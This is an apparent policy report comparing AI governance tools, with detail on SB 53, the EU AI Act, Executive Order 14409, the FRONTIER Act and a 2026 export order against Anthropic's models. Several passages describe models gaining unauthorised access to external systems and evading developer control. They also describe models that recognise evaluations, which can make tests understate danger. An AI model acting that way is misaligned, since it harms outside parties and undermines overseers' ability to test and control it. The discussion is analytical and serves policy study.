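# Choosing among AI governance instruments: deployment restriction, evaluation access and developer engagement

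## The three instruments and the goals they serve

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions and agreements that governments and others use to try to steer how companies build and release artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of why such models are hard to regulate: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used, and capabilities spread quickly to other actors. A government worried about a particular model can limit who may use it, have independent evaluators examine it, or work with its developer by agreement.

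### What each instrument changes

A deployment restriction changes who can use a model or one of its capabilities, by barring, delaying, withdrawing or narrowing that use. The strictest form is a total ban. A trusted-access release, which gives the model only to vetted users, is milder. Evaluation access changes what outsiders know by letting evaluators outside the developer test a model or examine the developer's systems, staff and records. Their findings prevent harm only if somebody acts on them. In developer engagement, the government uses dialogue, requests, agreements or public pledges to change what the developer agrees to do. No legal order backs these efforts, so the developer can stop cooperating.

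Real measures combine the three instruments. US Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. This is a form of developer engagement that provides evaluation access and delays release for as long as the developer chooses to wait. All three depend on the developer's consent and end if the developer withdraws it.

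Legislatures can restrict deployment by statute, and market regulators and export-control authorities can do so where existing law gives them the power. Government AI institutes and independent evaluators, such as the research non-profit METR, do most of the evaluation. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US has a centre in the Commerce Department, long known as CAISI and now called CAISSI, whose new name includes "superintelligence". The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, which carries Associated Press reporting. Despite its larger budget, the British institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly,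 2026). Almost any part of a government, including these institutes, can engage with developers.

Between April and November 2026 the US and UK governments either used or lacked each of these instruments in dealing with the same few companies. In April the American centre hired a director and dismissed them within days. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that by 9 July his administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. Kelly's report on the British institute followed on 25 September. On 18 November the Government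 Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit body, released the results of covert tests in which its investigators obtained attack-planning information from four leading chatbots.

### Stating a goal that someone can test

Choosing well among these instruments requires a clear goal. A usable goal specifies the harm, who would cause it, by what route, over what period, and how much remaining risk is acceptable. The size of the harm determines how much burden a measure can reasonably impose. The actor matters because a measure that stops an amateur may not slow an intelligence service at all. The period matters because a restriction that holds for six months is useful if defenders need six months to patch their systems, but close to useless if they need five years. Without an acceptable level of remaining risk, no one can judge whether a measure is sufficient.

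The EU already has a similar procedure. The *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary document that developers can use to show compliance with the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Signatories identify the risks from a model and write scenarios for each. They estimate the probability and severity of harm, as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. They compare the result with risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The comparison includes a safety margin for problems such as tests that did not reveal everything the model can do. Signatories may proceed only if they find the risk acceptable.

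CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers set their own level of acceptable risk, although they have to fix it in advance and so cannot loosen it when a launch date approaches. A government that wants a particular level of safety has to specify that level itself.

### Four routes to harm

The route deserves the most care, since every instrument reaches some routes and misses others.

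*Misuse of a released service.* A person with an account gets harmful help from a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The developer can refuse requests, monitor use and close accounts, so both safeguards and restrictions can be applied. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that congressional investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario with an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms put up some resistance, such as refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable. It also accepted Anthropic's objection that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparisons among platforms. The investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience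 as well. The tests are good evidence that safeguards fail against informed and patient people, but weaker evidence of how much the chatbots added to what such people could have found anyway.

*Misuse of open or stolen weights.* A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Whoever holds them can run the model privately and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot stop them by closing an account. The developer of an open-weight model offers the weights for download and cannot take them back, so any restriction has to come before release. Preventing theft depends on the developer's security. Signatories of the EU Code commit to protecting a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them.

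*Harmful action by a model inside the developer.* Companies use their own models in research and operations before releasing them to the public, and sometimes without ever releasing them. A model used this way can cause harm by attacking an outside system or evading its developer's control, and rules that begin at release do not cover that harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), addresses this gap. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but separately requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have already exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised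 access to external databases. Models could do either without being publicly released.

*A capability nobody has yet noticed.* Harm from an unnoticed capability still comes through a user, a thief or the model's own actions, but no one has put safeguards where it occurs. Testers may have missed the capability because they did too little to draw it out. There is also growing evidence that models can often tell when they are being evaluated, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a reason to fear that tests understate the danger. The British institute has issued technical guidance on gaps that open up during training and evaluation cycles, as Daws (2026) reported in October in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. Evaluation access is the natural instrument here, because a restriction can only be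 blunt when nobody knows which capability to restrict.

### From a slogan to a test

A minister might announce the goal of keeping dangerous cyber capability out of the wrong hands. This goal is so vague that almost any policy could be judged to meet it or fail it. "The wrong hands" could be a teenager's or a foreign army's. "Out of" could mean that the group never gets the model, or that it can use the model but the model refuses its dangerous requests.

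Existing texts supply some of the missing parts. SB 53 has a figure for severe harm: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The EU Code has a profile of a capable attacker without a state behind it, which it uses for threats to developers' own security: a force comparable to ten experienced professionals, several months of work, a budget of up to €1 million, major existing attack infrastructure and no prior access to the target. With those borrowed, the goal might read:

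> In the twelve months after release, access to the service should add no more than one percentage point to the chance that a non-state group of about ten professionals, with up to €1 million, carries out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

The twelve months and the one percentage point are only examples, and a government would have to defend its own figures, but using specific figures lets people disagree about something definite.

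Waiting to see whether an attack happens will not test this goal. Suppose the true chance of an attack were 10% a year, ten times the tolerated addition. Nine years in ten would still pass without an attack, and it would take 29 such years in a row before the chance of that happening by luck fell below 5%. Evaluators therefore need a substitute measure that they can observe now. One option is to give the same simulated target to teams that match the attacker profile, some with the service and some without, and to decide beforehand what difference in success would count as failure. The EU Code lists such "human uplift studies" among its examples of evaluation methods. Translating a laboratory difference into percentage points of real-world risk would still require judgement, and the reasoning should be written down where others can challenge it.

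Changing one part of the goal can change which instrument is suitable. If the concern is harm through stolen weights, evaluators learn little from measuring uplift among account holders and a lot from inspecting the developer's security. If the concern is that the model itself will cause harm inside the company, evaluators need internal records, and restricting customers' access achieves nothing.

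### What three existing texts aim at

Executive Order 14409, SB 53 and the EU's rules on systemic risk apply to roughly the same companies, but a comparison across the five parts shows that they serve rather different goals.

| Part of the goal | Executive Order 14409 | California SB 53 | EU AI Act with the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Threats to government and private information systems; theft of intellectual property | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Significant impact on the EU market, through reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society |
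| Actor | External threats, adversaries, criminals | Users of the model, or the model itself | Malicious actors, or the model itself |
| Route | Mainly cyber capability | Expert-level help with mass-casualty weapons; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by a model; escape from control | Four named risks: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation |
| Period | Deadlines for agencies only | None for the harm | The model's whole life |
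| Acceptable remaining risk | None stated | None stated | Set by the developer in advance |

The Congressional Research Service notes that the order has two aims, faster innovation and better security. The order has no rule for trading one against the other. Its 30- and 60-day deadlines make it possible to check whether agencies did their tasks, but not whether anyone is safer. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, so anything that section achieves has to come from cooperation.

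SB 53 is far more exact about harm. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, to follow it, and to report, but it sets no limit on the risk itself. Singer and colleagues say the law's purpose is to generate evidence for later policy. By that standard, it succeeds if accurate information reaches the state. Its definition of catastrophic risk also has a gap that matters for the minister's goal. The definition covers helping a person build a biological weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model conducts it with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On its face, that leaves out hackers who direct a model step by step.

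The EU definition covers the gang and much else. The wording of "systemic risk" on the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's online guide to the Act, includes negative effects on "society as a whole", provided the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale. The *Code of Practice* makes this workable by naming four risks that every signatory must assess. One is cyber offence, which includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors. Of the three texts, the European one comes closest to a complete goal, with the large reservation that the company fills in the last line.

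### Marginal risk

The sample goal above limits marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already allow. If the chance of the harm is *p*₁ with the model available and *p*₀ without it, the marginal risk is *p*₁ − *p*₀. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers centre their reasoning on marginal risk and compare foundation models with earlier technologies such as search engines. This recommendation is sound, because blaming a model for what a library already offers leads to restrictions that have drawbacks but don't prevent harm.

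Most of the dispute is then about *p*₀, and the laws differ on what belongs in it. SB 53 excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". An analysis for the California State Assembly lists an exemption for publicly available information among the bill's amendments. The enacted wording covers information a developer can show is in a textbook, but not information available only from a rival's model. The EU Code does allow comparison with other models. For instance, its commitment on security does not apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download.

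Excluding rival models from the baseline can make a developer responsible for a risk that would exist anyway. Including them can let risk accumulate. If ten successive models each add half a percentage point to the chance of a disaster, each looks harmless beside its predecessor, but together they add five points. The Code limits this accumulation by allowing a developer to treat a new model as "similarly safe" only by comparison with a reference model that either went on the market before the Code appeared or passed a full risk assessment itself.

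The same comparison should include marginal benefit. Anderljung and colleagues noted that automated discovery of software vulnerabilities could help defence more than offence if defenders find and patch flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

### Capability and compute thresholds

Since nobody can estimate marginal risk for every model, laws use thresholds to pick out the models that deserve attention. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value. The quantity may be a property of the developer (revenue, staff), the cost of building the model, the model's performance on tests, or its impact once in use. They advise choosing the kind that matches the purpose, then asking when the quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it.

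Compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* says that a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore presumed to pose a systemic risk under EU law but is not a frontier model under California's. This difference suggests that compute tracks danger only loosely. Algorithms are also becoming more efficient, and some computing now happens when a model is in use rather than in training. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds work best, if at all, as a first filter that takes little effort to apply. The Commission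 can partly correct for the EU threshold's limits by designating models that fall below it.

Executive Order 14409 uses a capability threshold instead. The director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models" with the help of a classified benchmark of cyber skills. These skills are much closer to the feared harm, but they can't be tested until a model has been built. Classifying the benchmark keeps it out of training data but also prevents outsiders from scrutinizing it.

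Even a good capability threshold measures only what a model can do, not how likely somebody is to use it that way, which also depends on safeguards, who has access and the state of the defences. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* criticises companies for typically checking test results against capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself. Crossing a threshold is a reason to examine the risk more closely, but it is a poor substitute for the goal of reducing risk.

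### Effectiveness, cost and sufficiency

People who argue about a measure are often answering different questions, some about its effectiveness and others about its sufficiency. Effectiveness is how much the measure reduces the harm compared with not taking it. Sufficiency is whether the measure, together with what is already in place, brings the remaining risk down to the level the goal states.

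Suppose the goal is to keep a model from adding more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster. If a model would add six points and a restriction cuts that to two, the restriction has removed two-thirds of the risk but still misses the goal. An agreement with the developer of a weaker model might cut its addition from 1.2 points to 0.9, which meets the goal even though it removes only a quarter of the risk. Anyone who compared the two measures on effectiveness alone would correctly rank the restriction higher, but would wrongly conclude that the weaker model is the one that needs more action.

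Neither calculation includes a measure's drawbacks. These include the loss of a tool that a hospital or bank could use to find its own vulnerabilities, the developer's lost sales, the evaluators' time, and perhaps less cooperation from the developer next year. The size of these drawbacks does not determine whether a measure is effective or adequate. If the only adequate measure has very large drawbacks, the government has to accept them or admit that it is tolerating more risk than its goal allows.

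The GAO tests show that safeguards can be effective without being sufficient. The platforms' safeguards had some effect, since they refused requests and suspended accounts, but they were insufficient to deny such help to a determined attacker, because a day's work was enough to get around them. A company can also comply fully with a procedure and still fall short of the goal. METR (2025) published a template, drawn mainly from the EU Code, that developers can adapt when writing a safety framework, but warned that it does not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

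## How governments restrict deployment: powers and procedure

The main forms of deployment restriction, from strictest to mildest, are approval before release, withdrawal or recall, an order cutting off a class of users, a national block, trusted-access release, and removal of a single capability. The EU and China have written powers for several of these. The United States has mostly relied on export-control law, which Congress wrote for other purposes.

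### Approval before release

Under an approval regime, a developer may not launch until an authority agrees. China comes closest. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice the filing works much like a licence, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The assessment is largely about content, including political content. The measures exempt models not offered to the public, so they do not cover a dangerous model that its developer uses only internally.

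Two American states tried a weaker restriction, a ban on releasing models that posed too much risk. The developer would judge the risk first, and the state's attorney general could sue. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban.

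California and New York both ended up with disclosure laws, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act respectively. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that New York's act takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of the state duties Tam lists lets an official refuse a launch.

### Withdrawal and recall

The EU has the clearest written power to remove a model from the market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can also request milder mitigation measures, but only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The article attaches no such condition to a recall, even though a recall is harsher. A provider would surely argue in court that a recall needs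 at least as much evidence.

The European Commission can evaluate a model under *Article 92* only if the documents a provider has supplied are not enough to judge its compliance, or if the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, wants to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the Act's scientific panel can prompt such an investigation. Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

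A company that refuses a request under Article 93 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

The European Commission can act faster in an emergency. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, but danger without such a finding is not enough. Because providers of the most capable models have a duty to mitigate systemic risk, a serious unmitigated danger would probably count as an infringement. The regulation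 gives providers at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and a right to see the Commission's file, but these safeguards apply to proceedings for fines and come too late to help a provider contest an interim measure on the day it receives one.

The Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026, and the procedural regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission has used its investigative powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set covered safety and security, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September,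 after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said publicly that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By early December the Commission appears not to have restricted or recalled any model.

The Commission's enforcement will be limited for a while. Its full powers over models that were on the market before August 2025 begin only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers first took effect.

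### Cutting off a class of users

In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart Mythos 5. Mondaq (2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. BIS can move quickly because it does not have to write a general rule first. It increasingly uses "is informed" letters to notify a single company that it needs a licence for particular products; the chipmaker Nvidia has received them about exports to China. BIS decides what triggers a letter, and wilfully breaking an export control is a federal crime.

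These controls suit chips sold to known buyers. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers and users exchange text with it, and the developer may know little about them beyond an email address and a payment card. Anthropic said it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so an order aimed at foreigners led to a shutdown for everyone. A commentary from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, adds that export controls normally target a defined end use, such as developing a weapon, and that this order named none.

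Nationality is also a poor proxy for danger. The government was concerned that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. An American criminal could do that as well as a foreign one, yet the order did not apply to Americans and did cover Anthropic's own foreign employees. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, challenged the order in court, but Anthropic did not.

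### Blocks, vetted access and single capabilities

A national block keeps a service out of one country while it runs elsewhere. Governments usually impose one for a breach of local law, often in a field other than AI safety. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT on privacy grounds in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks while it made changes. The provider normally does the blocking, under threat of fines. If it refuses, the government has to act through app stores and internet providers. China's interim measures provide for technical action against foreign services that break its rules. Anyone with a virtual private network can get around most such blocks, so they reduce ordinary use more than they stop determined attackers.

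In a trusted-access release, the developer vets users and closes the accounts of those who break the terms. This is often the developer's own decision, but governments have begun to ask for it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited its newest models to a small group of partners at the White House's request, The National reported. Such a request has no legal trigger, and refusing it carries no penalty. It works because the developer knows the government might take stronger action if it refuses, and OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models to an export order.

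The mildest form of restriction removes one capability and leaves the rest of the system on the market. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A general-purpose image generator can presumably stay on the market if its provider blocks that use. National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the percentage for defying a recall request. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep apps that generate such images off their stores, search results and platforms, since many of these apps come from small developers who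 are hard to reach directly.

### Bills in Congress

No federal bill on frontier models had become law by late November 2026, according to Tam. The most fully developed is *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and it uses the same scale of harm as California's SB 53. The bill would also stop states from requiring an outside certificate before release, which would rule out one form of state licensing.

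The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a company could pay up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, and up to $2 million a day for lacking the technical means to obey one. The department would consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

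Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had published no text by mid-September. The most restrictive proposal, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which only a federal judge could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

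The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them in a Congress controlled by Democrats, and a Republican president will be able to veto them.

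### Designing a restriction order

The Atlantic Council commentary, a response to the Fable 5 order, recommends that the Commerce Department publish criteria for restricting a deployed model and that Congress then write them into law. The criteria would define which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a problem must be to count as an emergency rather than a bug to patch, how much notice a company gets, and how it can appeal an order or have it narrowed.

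The commentary also proposes that the Commerce Department's evaluation centre conduct safety reviews, that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency supply threat data, and that BIS enforce a restriction only if the centre issued a written finding. The commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers of Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it based on new evidence.

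The FRONTIER Act covers the same ground in legislative text, and the European Commission's interim measures are the nearest power already in force.

| Element | Atlantic Council proposal | FRONTIER Act | EU interim measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Written, of broad and ongoing harm | Written, of imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order | Prima facie breach of the AI Act, plus urgency |
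| Scope | Public access to a deployed model | Any part of development, deployment or internal use | Can keep a model off the market |
| Notice to developer | Period fixed in public criteria | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time | None specified |
| Evidence | Finding by the evaluation centre | "Adequate evidence"; burden on the government at the hearing | Prima facie |
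| Appeal | Process fixed in public criteria | Hearing within the department, then federal court | EU courts |
| Expiry | 30 days, renewable on new evidence | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final; final orders renewable on a new finding | None specified |
| Conditions for lifting | None specified | Stated in the order; the Secretary must lift it once they are met | None specified |
| Notice to legislature | 48 hours | 3 days | None specified |

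The **finding** that officials must make determines when a government may act. "Broad, ongoing harm" is a poor test if the goal is to limit the chance of a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, because officials would have to wait until the harm had begun. The FRONTIER Act's test, a present or impending risk, allows them to act beforehand. It also makes mistakes more likely, because officials would be predicting an event that may never happen.

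**Scope** is where a good order can avoid the most unnecessary disruption. The FRONTIER Act allows a restriction to apply only to particular users, purposes or channels, or to depend on whether specified safeguards are present. The Secretary could, for example, suspend a model's ability to run code for unvetted users until the developer fixes a known way round its filters, without affecting anyone else's access. An order also covers modified versions of the model and, unless it provides otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This prevents a developer from avoiding the order by retraining the model slightly and releasing it under a new name.

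The two American designs differ on who judges the **evidence**. The Atlantic Council would let BIS act only if the evaluators agree. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule that official. Giving the evaluators a veto better protects developers against a politically motivated order, but it also gives a great deal of power to a centre that the Atlantic Council commentary itself describes as underfunded and without a confirmed director. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, which is the main complaint in *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules and license organisations but provides little for the office that would do this work.

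The **appeal** process in the FRONTIER Act can be slow. Suppose Commerce serves a provisional order on day 0. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide, so a developer that waits until day 10 may not get a decision until day 40. The provisional order lapses on day 45 at the latest, but a final order can replace it and run for another 90 days, to day 135, before it needs renewal. Until there is a final order, courts may review the provisional one only on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. After that, a judge can set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, a standard that resolves most doubts in officials' favor.

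Fable 5 was unavailable to the public for nineteen days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could have waited longer than that for a decision, even if it had requested a hearing immediately. The Atlantic Council's 30-day expiry would not have shortened the shutdown either. The requirement to give Congress a written reason within days would have made more difference, because it would have applied while the order was still in force.

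Expiry matters more for long orders, and for those the FRONTIER Act has the better rule. The Atlantic Council would require new evidence for each renewal, so an order could lapse for lack of it even though the danger had not changed. The FRONTIER Act requires a new finding on the current facts, which may be the same as before. Its weakness is that Commerce could renew an order indefinitely, so the **conditions for lifting** an order must partly replace the expiry date as a limit on its length. The bill requires every order to state these conditions and any corrective action that would remove the risk, and it gives the Secretary 14 days to answer a developer's application to lift the order.

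### Speed and secrecy

Most of the Atlantic Council's requirements would not delay an emergency order, because officials would write the public criteria beforehand and notify Congress afterwards. Only the written finding would delay it. If somebody has already reported a way round a model's safeguards, evaluators can try to reproduce it and should be able to confirm it within days. A suspicion that a model has an unnoticed capability could take weeks to test, and the proposal does not provide for action in the meantime.

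The FRONTIER Act's two stages solve this problem, but 45 days is a long time to keep a product offline based on a preliminary determination. It would probably be better to limit the provisional order to one or two weeks, with a short written statement of reasons, and to require the evaluators' full finding for anything longer.

A government can publish the kinds of capability and the level of severity that expose a model to restriction while keeping the test questions and the details of the flaw classified. An order that explains how to bypass a model's safeguards would help attackers, and a published test would let developers tune a model to score just below the threshold, but neither risk justifies keeping the criteria secret. The Atlantic Council draws roughly the same line, and the FRONTIER Act includes some procedures for applying it. Commerce may redact a final order but must justify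 the redaction, and Congress can receive a classified annex. The bill does not require Commerce to publish provisional orders, which leaves a gap in disclosure during the weeks when the public would know least.

Civil society groups have asked the White House to publish the secret parameters of its voluntary review framework, and the non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework itself, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

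The Atlantic Council also warns that, under its own plan, companies may stop telling the evaluation centre about problems if doing so can lead to a shutdown. Its commentary says review thresholds should therefore not depend on what firms volunteer, but the government then needs another source of information. The FRONTIER Act would create one by requiring the largest developers to retain licensed outside assessors. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

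A purpose-built order also has to replace the improvised ones, or officials will keep using whichever is easiest. The FRONTIER Act is written to be the only means by which any federal official may restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An agency could try to avoid this limit by citing a different ground. If BIS had described the Fable 5 order as an ordinary control on exporting sensitive technology, the clause might not have blocked the order.

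### The free-speech objection

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, argues that restrictions like the Fable 5 order raise First Amendment problems. John Coleman, its legislative counsel, told The National that people who develop and use AI keep their rights to share and receive information, to speak anonymously and to be free from compelled speech. He also complained that nobody outside the government knows what factors it uses to decide who gets access. After the order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect users' nationality, Mondaq reports, and users who have to prove their citizenship before asking a question are no longer anonymous.

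The main reply to the free-speech objection is that a government can regulate what software does without regulating what anyone says. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. A model that finds and exploits a flaw in a power station's software also performs a function, even if it expresses something too. The FRONTIER Act strengthens this reply because, like SB 53, it excludes publicly accessible information from its definition of catastrophic risk.

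The argument that an order regulates a model's function rather than speech works best for narrow orders. Disabling a tool that writes working exploits restricts very little speech. Suspending a whole general-purpose model also stops people from using it to draft letters, study history or criticise the government, so the order is much harder to describe as a rule about function.

In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof, that any restraint before a court rules must be brief, and that the court must rule promptly. Whether those rules apply to AI models is unsettled. If they do, the FRONTIER Act satisfies the first rule at its hearing stage but is vulnerable on the other two, since a provisional order can last 45 days before a court may review it. The Act's exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the law and to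 the Secretary's authority, but may not cover a claim that a particular order violates free speech. The Fable 5 order would have been more vulnerable, because it covered two whole models and the government published no reasons that a court or a user could test.

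## What deployment restrictions have achieved and cost

The evidence on deployment restrictions comes from a handful of cases and covers their drawbacks much better than the harm they prevented. Researchers can track how people's work changes when they lose a model, but nobody can count the attacks that a restriction stopped. The best-documented case is the American order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June 2026, which grew out of a milder restriction that Anthropic had imposed on itself two months earlier.

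### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks without human help. Anthropic judged it too dangerous to release publicly and instead offered it through Project Glasswing, a trusted-access release whose members would use it to find and patch flaws in their own software before attackers found them.

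Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe in *The week that changed AI* how quickly Glasswing's membership grew. It began with 12 American technology and financial firms and then added about 40 more US software companies in consultation with security agencies. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, which the administration approved. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. SC Media put the total at about 200 in mid-June.

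Mythos Preview found flaws in open-source code that human specialists had examined for decades. These discoveries show that the model is useful to defenders, but even a complete count of them would not show what the restriction achieved. A flaw remains dangerous until somebody writes a patch and users install it, and the same firms might have found the same flaws if everyone had had the model. The restriction gives defenders a head start. Measuring it would require knowing when members patched each flaw and when attackers could first have found it with another tool.

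Exclusion also had drawbacks. Foreign governments and businesses pressed for access so that they could secure their own code. Zack Korman, cofounder of the security start-up Embroidery, noted that Glasswing kept Mythos's cyber capabilities from most defenders. A hospital outside the programme still benefits when a member patches software that both use, but it gets no help with software that only the hospital runs. The complaint is plausible, but it included no figure for breaches or losses.

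Each new member also gave the government another reason to worry about leaks. According to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials suspected one late addition, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post reported that the growing list damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

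### Three days on the market

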